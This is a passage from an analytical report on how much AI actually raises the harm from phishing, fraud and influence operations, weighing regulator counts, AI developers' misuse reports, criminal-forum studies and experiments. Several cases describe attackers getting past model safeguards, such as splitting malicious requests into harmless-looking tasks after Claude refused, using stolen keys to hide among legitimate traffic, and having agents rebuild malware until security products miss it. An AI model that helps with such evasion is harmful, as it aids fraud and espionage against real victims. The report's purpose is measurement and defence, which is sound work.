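A count from Japan shows a larger change but is weaker evidence about AI. Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026) that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, at least seven times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers unauthorised access by any method. It may also overstate the number of separate attacks, because one break-in at a company that stores data for many others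 could lead each of them to file a report.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). A warning of this kind doesn't provide a count to compare with earlier months.

Britain's NCSC reported more attacks with AI, but some of those attackers might otherwise have attacked by hand. If a country goes from 100 manual attacks a month to 60 manual and 60 AI-assisted ones, it has 60 more AI-assisted attacks but only 20 more attacks in all. The Japanese count includes every reported breach, so it would capture the overall increase, but it doesn't separate out AI's contribution. Together, the British and Japanese evidence makes it likely that AI contributed to a real increase in hacking, but doesn't show how much it contributed.

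The NCSC describes attacks on exposed systems, while Microsoft counted emails, so the similar timing doesn't establish a link between those attacks and the September jump in Microsoft's phishing count. Records of breaches and losses can't yet show whether they are linked, because Verizon's latest data end in October 2025 and the FBI's in December 2025.

### Why before-and-after comparisons don't measure uplift

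The number of attacks on record depends on how many attacks take place and on what share of them someone detects and reports. AI is only one influence on the first of these. The change in a count between two periods is therefore a product of three factors:

change in the count = AI's effect on attacks × other effects on attacks × change in the share recorded

Microsoft's phishing count in the second quarter was 0.92 times its count in the first. This ratio is the product of factors whose individual values are unknown. Each row of the following table shows invented values that multiply to give the same ratio.

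| AI's effect on attacks | Other effects on attacks | Change in the share recorded | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.00 | × 0.92 | × 1.00 | × 0.92 |
| × 1.20 | × 0.85 | × 0.90 | × 0.92 |
| × 1.50 | × 0.56 | × 1.10 | × 0.92 |

The attack count is the same in the first row, where AI has no effect, as in the last, where AI increases attacks by half. This is confounding, in which several causes change at once and the data don't separate their effects.

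Changes in attack methods are an especially large problem for email counts. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's email count fell while scammers made more use of phone calls and chat. Malicious calls through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. A contributor to the APWG's report saw voice phishing rise 20% and text-message phishing rise 40% in one quarter. If AI made convincing phone scams easier to run, criminals might send fewer emails, and the email count would fall while the harm rose.

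Better defences can also keep losses from rising despite uplift. Suppose AI makes attackers 30% more successful, while better security and faster bank freezes prevent 25% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed. Losses would then fall by 2.5% (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975). The uplift would still be 30%, because uplift is the difference AI makes to the same attackers facing the same defences. The nearly flat losses from business email compromise are therefore compatible with substantial uplift, but they make it unlikely that AI multiplied the harm several times over, unless defences improved almost as much or victims began to report far fewer of their losses.

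Ordinary fluctuations also make all but very large effects hard to see. Microsoft's monthly count of phishing emails ranged from about 2.1 billion to 3.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If AI had added 10% to phishing, the increase would have been about 200 to 300 million emails a month, far less than the roughly 900 million difference between the highest and lowest months.

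## Reports of misuse from AI developers and security firms

Companies that run AI models can see what attackers ask the models to do, which neither email filters nor crime statistics record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on attackers they have caught, and security firms report what they learn from investigating break-ins. These reports leave little doubt that criminals and governments use AI for phishing and fraud, but they contain almost no evidence of how well those attackers would have done without it.

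### How a case gets into a report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A case usually begins when automated safeguards flag an account or when Anthropic's investigators come across it. Some begin with an outside tip, as when a project that tracks Russia's Wagner Group alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people and try to identify them. Anthropic bans the accounts, shares some of its findings with authorities and other companies, and chooses which cases to publish.

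AI developers' reports miss many attackers because a company can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose such models for that reason. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each developer may see only part of it.

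Attackers who do use a company's models can still escape notice. One attacker in Anthropic's report used stolen access keys, which mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Claude refused an Iranian attacker's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the attacker had more success after splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

Operations also often continue after a ban, when the company can no longer observe them. Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and its operator returned within days. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Banning him did not affect the finished system because it runs on local models.

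The last step is publication, where cases are selected deliberately. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this selection can change the mix of routine and unusual operations, assuming that all the earlier steps treat both alike.

| Stage | Routine operations | Unusual operations | Share that are unusual |
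|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| They use this company's models | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| The company detects them | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Investigators gather enough detail | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| The company publishes the case | 1 | 4 | 80% |

A reader of the five published cases would conclude that most misuse is unusual, although nine in ten operations are routine. Publishing the most striking cases is a sensible way to warn other companies, but these cases can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

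### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's capacity to enable the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

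Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole increase. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 more dangerous ones in each half-year. If Anthropic caught 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the dangerous group in the first half-year, it would have 200 low-risk accounts and 100 dangerous ones, so 33% would be dangerous. If it then caught 25% of the dangerous group in the second, it would have 250 dangerous accounts and still 200 low-risk ones, and the dangerous share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers.

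Attackers' requests in the study also shifted towards work inside networks they had already entered. For example, requests related to finding accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%. This makes a real change more plausible, but Anthropic would also record more of these requests if it got better at spotting them. The 832 accounts were also only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what the attackers did.

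Use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves. Mishcon de Reya suggests that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. They may instead have moved to other models, since phishing emails don't require a powerful one; small open models were enough at Braunschweig. Phishing was still a major use. Verizon's 2026 breach report analyzes Anthropic's data, and according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining initial access to a system.

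The risk score rates what an attacker did or tried to do with Claude. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody estimated what the same attacker would have achieved without Claude. A skilled hacker who used Claude to save an hour could score higher than a beginner who could have done nothing alone.

### Three cases of phishing and fraud

Anthropic's September report defines uplift much as researchers do, as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. The company says it tries to assess uplift by looking at an attack's speed, scale and depth. Its fraud and phishing cases show how much this kind of assessment can establish.

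In the largest fraud case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, and Claude wrote their messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. These users had to buy in-app coins after using up their message quota. The studio hired real people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

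The scheme clearly reached many people, but Anthropic does not estimate how much money they lost or what the studio could have done without AI. A rough calculation suggests that AI saved a lot of labour. The personas sent almost 170,000 messages a day, so if one worker could write 500, the studio would have needed about 340 workers to match them. But the uplift in harm depends on what the studio would actually have done without AI. It might have hired those workers, run a smaller scam or used scripted replies. Anthropic says the scheme was much larger than a 2025 case in which someone offered scammers a bot that wrote dating messages. Because both cases involved AI, the comparison shows growth in one kind of misuse rather than uplift.

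The main phishing case concerns Russian espionage. Public reports link the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state, and Anthropic's evidence is consistent with that link. The attacker used AI to research and register domains, set up email servers, send the phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. Other AI agents checked whether security products had detected the attacker's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

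In this operation, the attacker targeted more than 20 organisations and stole mail from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office. Anthropic says AI increased the attacker's speed, but doesn't say how long the same work would have taken by hand. The attacker was probably already capable without AI, because Midnight Blizzard was breaking into government networks before ChatGPT existed. The case report doesn't establish whether AI only saved the group labour and perhaps weeks of work, or also let it reach more victims, for example eight organisations instead of four.

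In Google's cases, attackers used AI at an earlier stage, to research targets before emailing them. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details as the first step in a phishing campaign against targets in Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers asked models to map the staff of large companies' finance, security and personnel departments. It says this allows "higher-fidelity phishing lures", but does not report how many recipients responded to them.

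These observations confirm one assumption behind the experiments on personalised phishing, that real attackers use AI to research their targets. They can't confirm the size of the effect, because a request to Gemini for someone's job title doesn't show whether that person later clicked.

Security firms see misuse from the victims' side. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes attackers using AI to research targets, forge documents, adapt messages to the recipient's role, maintain fake identities, write malicious software and sort stolen data. In some cases AI conducts ransom negotiations. Microsoft says people usually still direct these attacks. Its one comparison of phishing click rates, 54% with AI and 12% without, almost certainly comes from the experiment on 101 volunteers.

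### Judging influence campaigns by their reach

Covert influence campaigns try to change opinions, so they rarely leave a financial loss or a hacked email account to count. AI companies often judge them by how far their material spread. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from Category 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category 6.

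OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

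However, AI's part in the campaign was modest. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, though they did have it write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The centre's local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, seem to have produced much of its published research. The Category 5 rating therefore measures the whole campaign, most of which might have gone ahead without AI.

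The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. The articles had a larger potential audience because editors accepted them, but it is unclear how many the editors would have rejected without ChatGPT's improvements.

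Anthropic's cases also suggest that reach depends more on distribution than on how much text AI produces. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the operation Category 2. Anthropic rated the Russian operation in the Central African Republic Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

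None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence campaigns scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Category 5 campaign depended largely on staff and traditional methods, so the rise in ratings from 2 to 5 in just over two years does not necessarily reflect growing uplift.

Reach is even less useful as a measure of phishing, where an attacker may need to deceive only one person. When OpenAI assessed an operation that combined public posts with private approaches to targets, it rated the public part at the low end of Category 2 but said there was too little evidence to judge the effect of the social engineering.

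### New abilities or more speed

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were gaining productivity from AI but not yet new capabilities. In November, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. OpenAI was more cautious that autumn, finding that attackers were adding AI to their existing tools instead of building new workflows around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025).

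Statements from 2026 show no steady trend. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group again described "productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering, and malware development". In May, it reported the first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped develop. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which contained many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them in time. The same report describes a group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws, work that Google called "impractical to manage without AI assistance". For influence campaigns, though, Google found that AI had created no "breakthrough capabilities".

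Microsoft said in April that "the techniques have not fundamentally changed; the precision, velocity, and volume have". Verizon's May report reached a similar conclusion. It said AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but warned that this assessment might already be out of date (quoted in CGTN, 2026). Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in the report involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. These findings don't independently confirm what Anthropic says, because Verizon based them on attackers whom Anthropic had caught.

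The absence of new techniques in reported attacks reveals little about how much AI helped the attackers. Anthropic's September report states that "none of the operations in this report depended on some entirely novel technique", and one of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". These claims are compatible because a technique that defenders already know can still be new to the person using it. If a beginner can now carry out a break-in that only experts could manage before, the beginner's uplift is enormous even though every step is familiar to defenders.

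It is less clear whether AI has turned beginners into capable attackers. Anthropic's best example is a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political and related organisations and got into at least 14. Anthropic says campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an expert judgement, not a measurement. The activist worked alone but wasn't necessarily unskilled, since he built his own tool for finding exposed access keys. In another of Anthropic's cases, two of the attackers were students at a computer engineering school, and one had been an intern at a security company. These cases are better evidence that AI lets a competent person do the work of a team than that it makes beginners capable.

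### What criminals tell each other

Studies of criminal forums provide evidence from people who have nothing to sell to defenders. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a collection of forum posts maintained by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. According to CoinGeek, they took 97,895 threads that began after ChatGPT's release and read 3,203 of them closely. They treat cybercrime as an economy of small start-ups, in which a new tool spreads only if it is worth the time it takes to learn.

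This helps explain their finding that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. According to the University of Strathclyde, where one of the authors works, many offenders lacked the skills, time or resources to turn AI tools into new criminal capabilities. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) reports that coding assistants were most useful to people who could already program, and that the safeguards in major chatbots limited some harmful uses. AI worked best for hiding patterns that defenders look for and for running social media bots for harassment and fraud, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

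The security company Sophos had found much the same attitude earlier. In November 2023 it reported a lot of scepticism about AI on the forums it studied. Its follow-up a year later, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, reported that many users remained sceptical, though attitudes had shifted slightly.

The forums and the company reports probably differ mainly because they cover different people. Forums attract many beginners and small-time fraudsters, while state espionage groups have no reason to discuss their methods there. Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, so it leaves out people who tried a chatbot, got little from it and gave up. If 95 of 100 offenders gain almost nothing from AI and five gain a great deal, the forum study and Anthropic's report could both be accurate. Anthropic's report also covers a later period, with cases running to August 2026,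 five months after Hughes and colleagues published.

### What an incident database counts

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, don't necessarily avoid the problem of companies choosing their own cases, because their entries can come from company data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies events in news articles as AI incidents, where harm has occurred, or AI hazards, where it might. One of the incidents it lists, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails*, is the study by Hao and colleagues of emails that Barracuda detected.

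That study estimated how many emails AI wrote and didn't measure whether they harmed anyone. The entry still cites "realized harm" as the reason for calling it an incident, in an explanation labeled as AI-generated. The entry also attributes over half of all spam and malicious emails to AI, although the estimate for business email compromise was only about 14%. The OECD cautions that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

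A count of such entries can therefore give equal weight to a fraud against one person, a dating scam that reached 25,000 people and a statistical study. The count also depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it could double in a year because AI crime had become a popular subject. The individual entries can still help researchers find cases to investigate.

### Cases as early warnings

One well-documented case is enough to show that attackers use AI in a particular way, and a good report also explains how they do it. Even a large number of selected cases can't show how common the practice is, because the companies don't know how many attackers they missed, or how much difference it makes, because they rarely have a comparison without AI.

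One argument for case reports is that statistics arrive too late. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out much of a break-in by itself. The breach records in Verizon's 2026 report ended in October 2025, so they could not have shown whether such attacks were spreading. A year after Anthropic's warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI agents. Anyone who waited for a measurable increase before preparing would have lost most of that year.

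Case reports can also expose operations that would otherwise stay hidden. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which let OpenAI connect them to campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia.

One successful warning is a good reason to take the reports seriously, but it doesn't establish how reliable they are. Companies have described many other novel uses of AI, and some may never spread beyond the attackers who first tried them. To judge the warnings, someone would have to list every new method in the 2025 reports and check how many had become common a year or two later.

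## Why laboratory and field estimates differ

AI can greatly increase responses to phishing emails while barely changing the recorded totals for breaches and losses. The effect on those totals depends on how many attackers use AI and on what happens between a click and a loss.

### Harm as a product

The harm from phishing in a year is a product of seven factors:

harm = attackers × emails per attacker × share delivered × click rate × share of clicks that yield usable access × share of those turned into a loss × loss per case

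In business email compromise, the target often replies instead of clicking, but the structure is the same. The table shows a hypothetical year in which AI raises the click rate from 4% to 10% and changes nothing else.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent (100 attackers, 10,000 each) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Emails delivered (20%) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Clicks (4% or 10%) | 8,000 | 20,000 |
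| Usable access (10% of clicks) | 800 | 2,000 |
| Losses (5% of those) | 40 | 100 |
| Money lost ($5,000 per case) | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Harm rises by the same ratio as clicks, 2.5, only because the other six factors stay the same. In general, the harm ratio is the product of seven ratios, one per factor, and a click experiment estimates just one of them.

A defence that works equally well against AI emails and other emails doesn't change the ratio of their losses. If a better filter halved the share delivered, losses would fall to $250,000 for AI emails and $100,000 for the others. The ratio would still be 2.5, but AI would add $150,000 of harm instead of $300,000. Filters and multifactor authentication can therefore explain why AI phishing does less damage than its click rates suggest, but they can explain a smaller ratio only if they affect AI emails differently from others.

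### Filters and stolen passwords

Filters may well treat AI-written and ordinary phishing emails differently. Heiding and colleagues had two models rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and counted a score of at least 50 out of 100 as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all 51 emails that AI had written for the volunteers, but only 81% of 53 ordinary phishing emails, so almost no AI emails would reach the inbox if it were the filter. GPT-4o caught 15% of the AI emails and 69% of the ordinary ones. If it were the filter, AI emails would reach the inbox 2.7 times as often as ordinary phishing (85% against 31%), which would add to any advantage in clicks.

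Email providers can't simply adopt the better filter. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 18%. Cost is another obstacle, because the cheapest model that Heiding and colleagues priced costs $3.36 per thousand emails, and screening the 5.2 billion emails that Microsoft handles each day would cost about $17 million.

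Less is known about what happens after the click. Bethany and colleagues compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails written by a communications professional. For both, about 44% of the people who clicked then entered their login details, so the ratio between GPT-4 and the professional was about the same for stolen logins as for clicks.

A stolen login may not open the account the attacker wants. In *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017) identified 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits over one year, and found that only about 25% of phishing victims had their current Google password exposed. Multifactor authentication stops some attempts that use a working password, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Czybik and colleagues consider technical controls like this the most reliable protection, because some recipients will always click.

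### Money mules as a bottleneck

Turning a stolen bank password into money is harder than it looks. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. Banks therefore need to be able to reverse any transfer that requires only a password, because otherwise customers could send money to an account they secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund.

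Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule loses $8,100 overall, the same amount the thief gained.

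Mules are scarce because most can be used only once. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. *Phishing and Money Mules* also identifies recruiting mules as the bottleneck and suggests this is why stolen credentials sell so cheaply.

A bottleneck can cancel the effect of a higher click rate. In the invented year above, suppose the attackers had 40 mules who could each handle one transfer. They would cause 40 losses whether they had 800 usable passwords or 2,000. The share of passwords that led to a loss would fall from 5% to 2%, offsetting the entire increase in clicks. AI would help only by giving the attackers more accounts to choose from, so they could rob the richest ones.

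This argument has weakened since 2011. It concerns American consumers' bank accounts, and cryptocurrency now gives criminals another way to move money irreversibly. In business email compromise, the victim authorises the payment, so the thief needs no bank password but still needs an account to receive the money, as in the Missouri property case. AI might also ease the bottleneck by writing the deceptive job offers that criminals use to recruit mules.

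Florêncio and Herley also argue that new thieves enter as long as stealing passwords pays, while banks and browser makers respond with better defences. More thieves then share a shrinking pool of money. AI could therefore increase one attacker's earnings if the others don't have it, yet add much less to total losses once they all do.

### How a large effect can disappear in the totals

Even without a bottleneck, AI can affect only the attacks in which someone uses it. Suppose there are *N* phishing campaigns, each of which would succeed *s* times on average without AI. If AI multiplies success by *u* in a share *a* of the campaigns, the total is

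*N*(1 − *a*)*s* + *Naus* = *Ns*[1 + *a*(*u* − 1)]

Total success is therefore multiplied by 1 + *a*(*u* − 1).

Suppose phishing that uses AI succeeds 2.5 times as often as other phishing, which is close to the published click ratios from Braunschweig. Suppose also that 14% of phishing uses AI, the estimated share for business email compromise in April 2025. Successful phishing would then rise by 21% (0.14 × 1.5). If 28% of breaches begin with phishing, as in Microsoft's investigations, and other breaches stay constant, total breaches would rise by about 6% (28% of 21%). If every phishing campaign used AI, total breaches would rise by 42%.

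| AI multiplies success by | AI in 14% of campaigns | AI in 50% | AI in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | +3% | +11% | +22% |
| 2.5 | +6% | +21% | +42% |
| 4.5 | +14% | +49% | +98% |

The entries are increases in all breaches. (The 28% comes from a period when some attackers already used AI, and correcting for this would lower the 6% to about 5%.)

Ordinary variation could easily hide a rise of 6%. If a company investigates about 500 breaches a year, chance alone will typically change the count by about 6% from one year to the next. The company would need to investigate more than 2,000 breaches a year to distinguish such a rise from chance. The rise would also be spread over the 29 months between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, which comes to about 2.4% a year.

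The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change how many emails attackers send. Suppose attackers who adopt AI triple their output. The 14% of emails written with AI would then come from about 5% of attackers, and the total number of emails would be 10% higher than without AI. Total success would be multiplied by 1.33 instead of 1.21.

Another assumption is that AI use is unrelated to skill, which the findings of Hughes and colleagues make doubtful. Total success would be multiplied by 1.49 if the attackers who use AI were already three times as successful as the rest, and by 1.08 if they were only a third as successful. However, skilled attackers may gain less from AI per email, since the human expert at Braunschweig did much better than the models.

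The values of *u* and *a* also describe different uses of AI. It was used to tailor messages at Braunschweig, but apparently mostly to polish them in the 14%. If polishing multiplies clicks by only 1.1, the ratio of GPT-4's click rate to the communications professional's, breaches would rise by 0.4%.

### The 50-fold profit estimate

The estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable might seem to contradict such small effects. Heiding and colleagues calculate the profit from one email as

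profit = *mpq* − (*wt* + *C*)

Here *m* is the money from a successful attack, *p* the click rate, *q* the share of clicks that lead to a payment, *w* the attacker's hourly wage in other work, *t* the hours spent on the email, and *C* the cost of computing and internet domains. Dividing by *t* gives the profit per hour of labour.

They set *m* at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for *q*, so they used conversion rates from marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 2.35% for the median industry and 7.9% for food and drink. At the highest rate, an AI email brings in $5.79 and a human expert's email $5.82. The difference in profit comes almost entirely from labour time, which they count as one minute for each AI email and 30 minutes for each expert email.

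The 50× figure probably comes from the preprint, in which Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage and found profits of $338.60 an hour with AI and $6.10 for the expert, a ratio of about 55. The journal version uses a lower worldwide wage, which changes the profits to $341.90 and $9.40 and the ratio to 36, although the abstract still gives "up to 50×". The next table shows how this ratio changes when one input changes.

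| Input changed | AI, profit per hour | Human expert, profit per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (journal version, highest *q*) | $342 | $9.40 | 36 |
| Median *q* instead of the highest | $98 | $1.20 | about 80 |
| Ten minutes of follow-up for each click | $52 | $7.60 | 7 |
| Expert's 30 minutes shared among all 24 recipients | $342 | $277 | 1.2 |

Both profits fall at the median conversion rate, but the ratio more than doubles because its denominator, the expert's profit, is close to zero. At the lowest conversion rate the expert loses money, so the ratio has no useful meaning.

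The last row matters most. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, but Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of labour for every recipient. If those 30 minutes are counted only once, AI's advantage nearly disappears. Heiding and colleagues reasonably reply that one text wouldn't suit a large and varied audience. But the control email, a generic phishing message, also uses one text for everyone, and they still count 15 minutes per recipient. If those 15 minutes were spread over 1,000 recipients, the control email would earn about $4,900 per hour of labour, far more than the AI emails.

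Profit per hour of labour is a poor measure when a process needs hardly any labour, and profit per recipient is more informative. At the highest conversion rate, AI phishing earns about 4.6 times as much per recipient as a widely sent control email. This is essentially the ratio of their click rates, so the profit model provides little independent evidence that AI multiplies the harm.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money and that their profit estimates are probably too high. They include a cost of $16,120 for developing the software. With their click rate of 54% and the median conversion rate, an attacker would recover that cost after emailing about 9,900 people. With the 10% click rate measured at Braunschweig, it would take about 69,000 people, and at the lowest conversion rate the attacker would lose a little money on every email.

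### Why crude emails can pay better

The profit model gives every email the same *q*, so a click on a crude email is worth as much as a click on a convincing one. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that 51% of the emails in an online catalogue of such scams mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many people associate Nigeria with fraud. Claiming to be from somewhere else would surely get more replies.

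Herley argues that an absurd story saves the scammer time. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but the scammer then has to spend hours persuading each person who replies, and that time is wasted if the person becomes suspicious halfway through. An absurd story puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay.

Let *d* be the share of targets who will eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who won't. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

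*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

The table applies this to an invented scam in which each victim pays $2,000. The convincing email gets 100 times as many replies as the crude one but only 2.5 times as many payments.

| | Crude email | Convincing email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 2 | 5 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to pursue | $3,800 | −$10,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.20 to pursue | $3,998 | $9,800 |

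If each reply costs the scammer $20, the scam is profitable only when more than 1% of those who reply pay, and only 0.5% of those who answer the convincing email do. In an experiment that counted replies, the convincing email would score 100 times better, but a scammer who used it would lose money. If each reply costs $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the convincing email becomes the better choice.

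AI could reduce the work of handling each reply by taking over the conversation, as Claude did for the dating apps in Anthropic's September report. Much of AI's effect on scams may therefore come after the first message, where an experiment that only measures clicks can't capture it.

Little direct evidence supports Herley's theory. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted the emails scammers sent, not which ones persuaded people to pay. Most crude emails might come from beginners who rarely succeed, while a few better scammers make the money. The theory also doesn't apply to password theft, because a fake login page can handle any number of victims without extra work.

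### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley argue more broadly in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a criminal who attacks many people needs to make a profit on average, so a method can work on some victims and still not be worth using. In their example, guessing passwords from the name of the victim's dog might open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

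Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classifies attacks by whether they scale, meaning that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. He counts generic phishing as scalable, but not spear phishing, which requires someone to research each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that only a tiny fraction of users will ever face an attack that requires individual effort.

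AI could matter most by lowering the cost of researching each target. Suppose that this research costs $1 per target, that one target in 1,000 can be robbed, and that each robbery yields $100. Attacking a million people would cost $1 million and bring in $100,000, so the attacker would lose money. At the three cents per email that Czybik and colleagues calculated, the same attack would cost $30,000 and make a $70,000 profit. It would still be non-scalable under Herley's definition, because its cost grows with each target, but it would now be worth carrying out.

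Without AI, people whom no human attacker would bother to target individually would receive generic phishing or no attack at all. AI can therefore increase the harm to them even if it performs worse than a human expert.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, extend the argument to what happens after a break-in. They say attackers have had to choose between breadth (treating millions of victims alike) and depth (studying one valuable target), and that language models could allow both. Mistakes matter little in this kind of work, since an attacker whose software fails 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the value.

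Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find passwords in a public collection of half a million emails from employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company. The model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged as passwords were correct. A conventional scanning tool found about 300, with just under 70% correct. The model cost about $60 to $100 to run and the conventional tool $1.50, so the model was worth using if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. The experiment shows that AI can find valuable information more thoroughly, but not that criminals could turn it into money. Carlini and colleagues also say that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, though falling prices would change that.

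AI could therefore increase the number of emails per attacker, the share of break-ins that lead to a loss, and the loss per case, none of which a click experiment measures. The limits Florêncio and Herley describe still apply, because easier research doesn't stop a bank from reversing a transfer. Criminals would profit most where research was most of the work and the money was easy to move.

### Why both kinds of evidence may understate uplift

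Most of the experiments used models that were small or are now old. At Braunschweig, the human researcher's tailored emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, about 4.1 times the rate for generic emails among people with public information available about them. If a late-2026 model could match that, the dilution formula would give a 12% rise in breaches if attackers used AI in 14% of campaigns and a 43% rise if they used it in half. The advance warning to staff probably lowered the click rates, but its effect on the ratio is unclear.

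Field data can miss much AI use. A weak detector could measure a true AI share of 35% as only 14%. With *u* at 2.5, the expected rise in breaches would be 15% using the true share but 6% using the measured one. Victims also take time to discover and report losses, and annual reports appear months after the attacks they cover.

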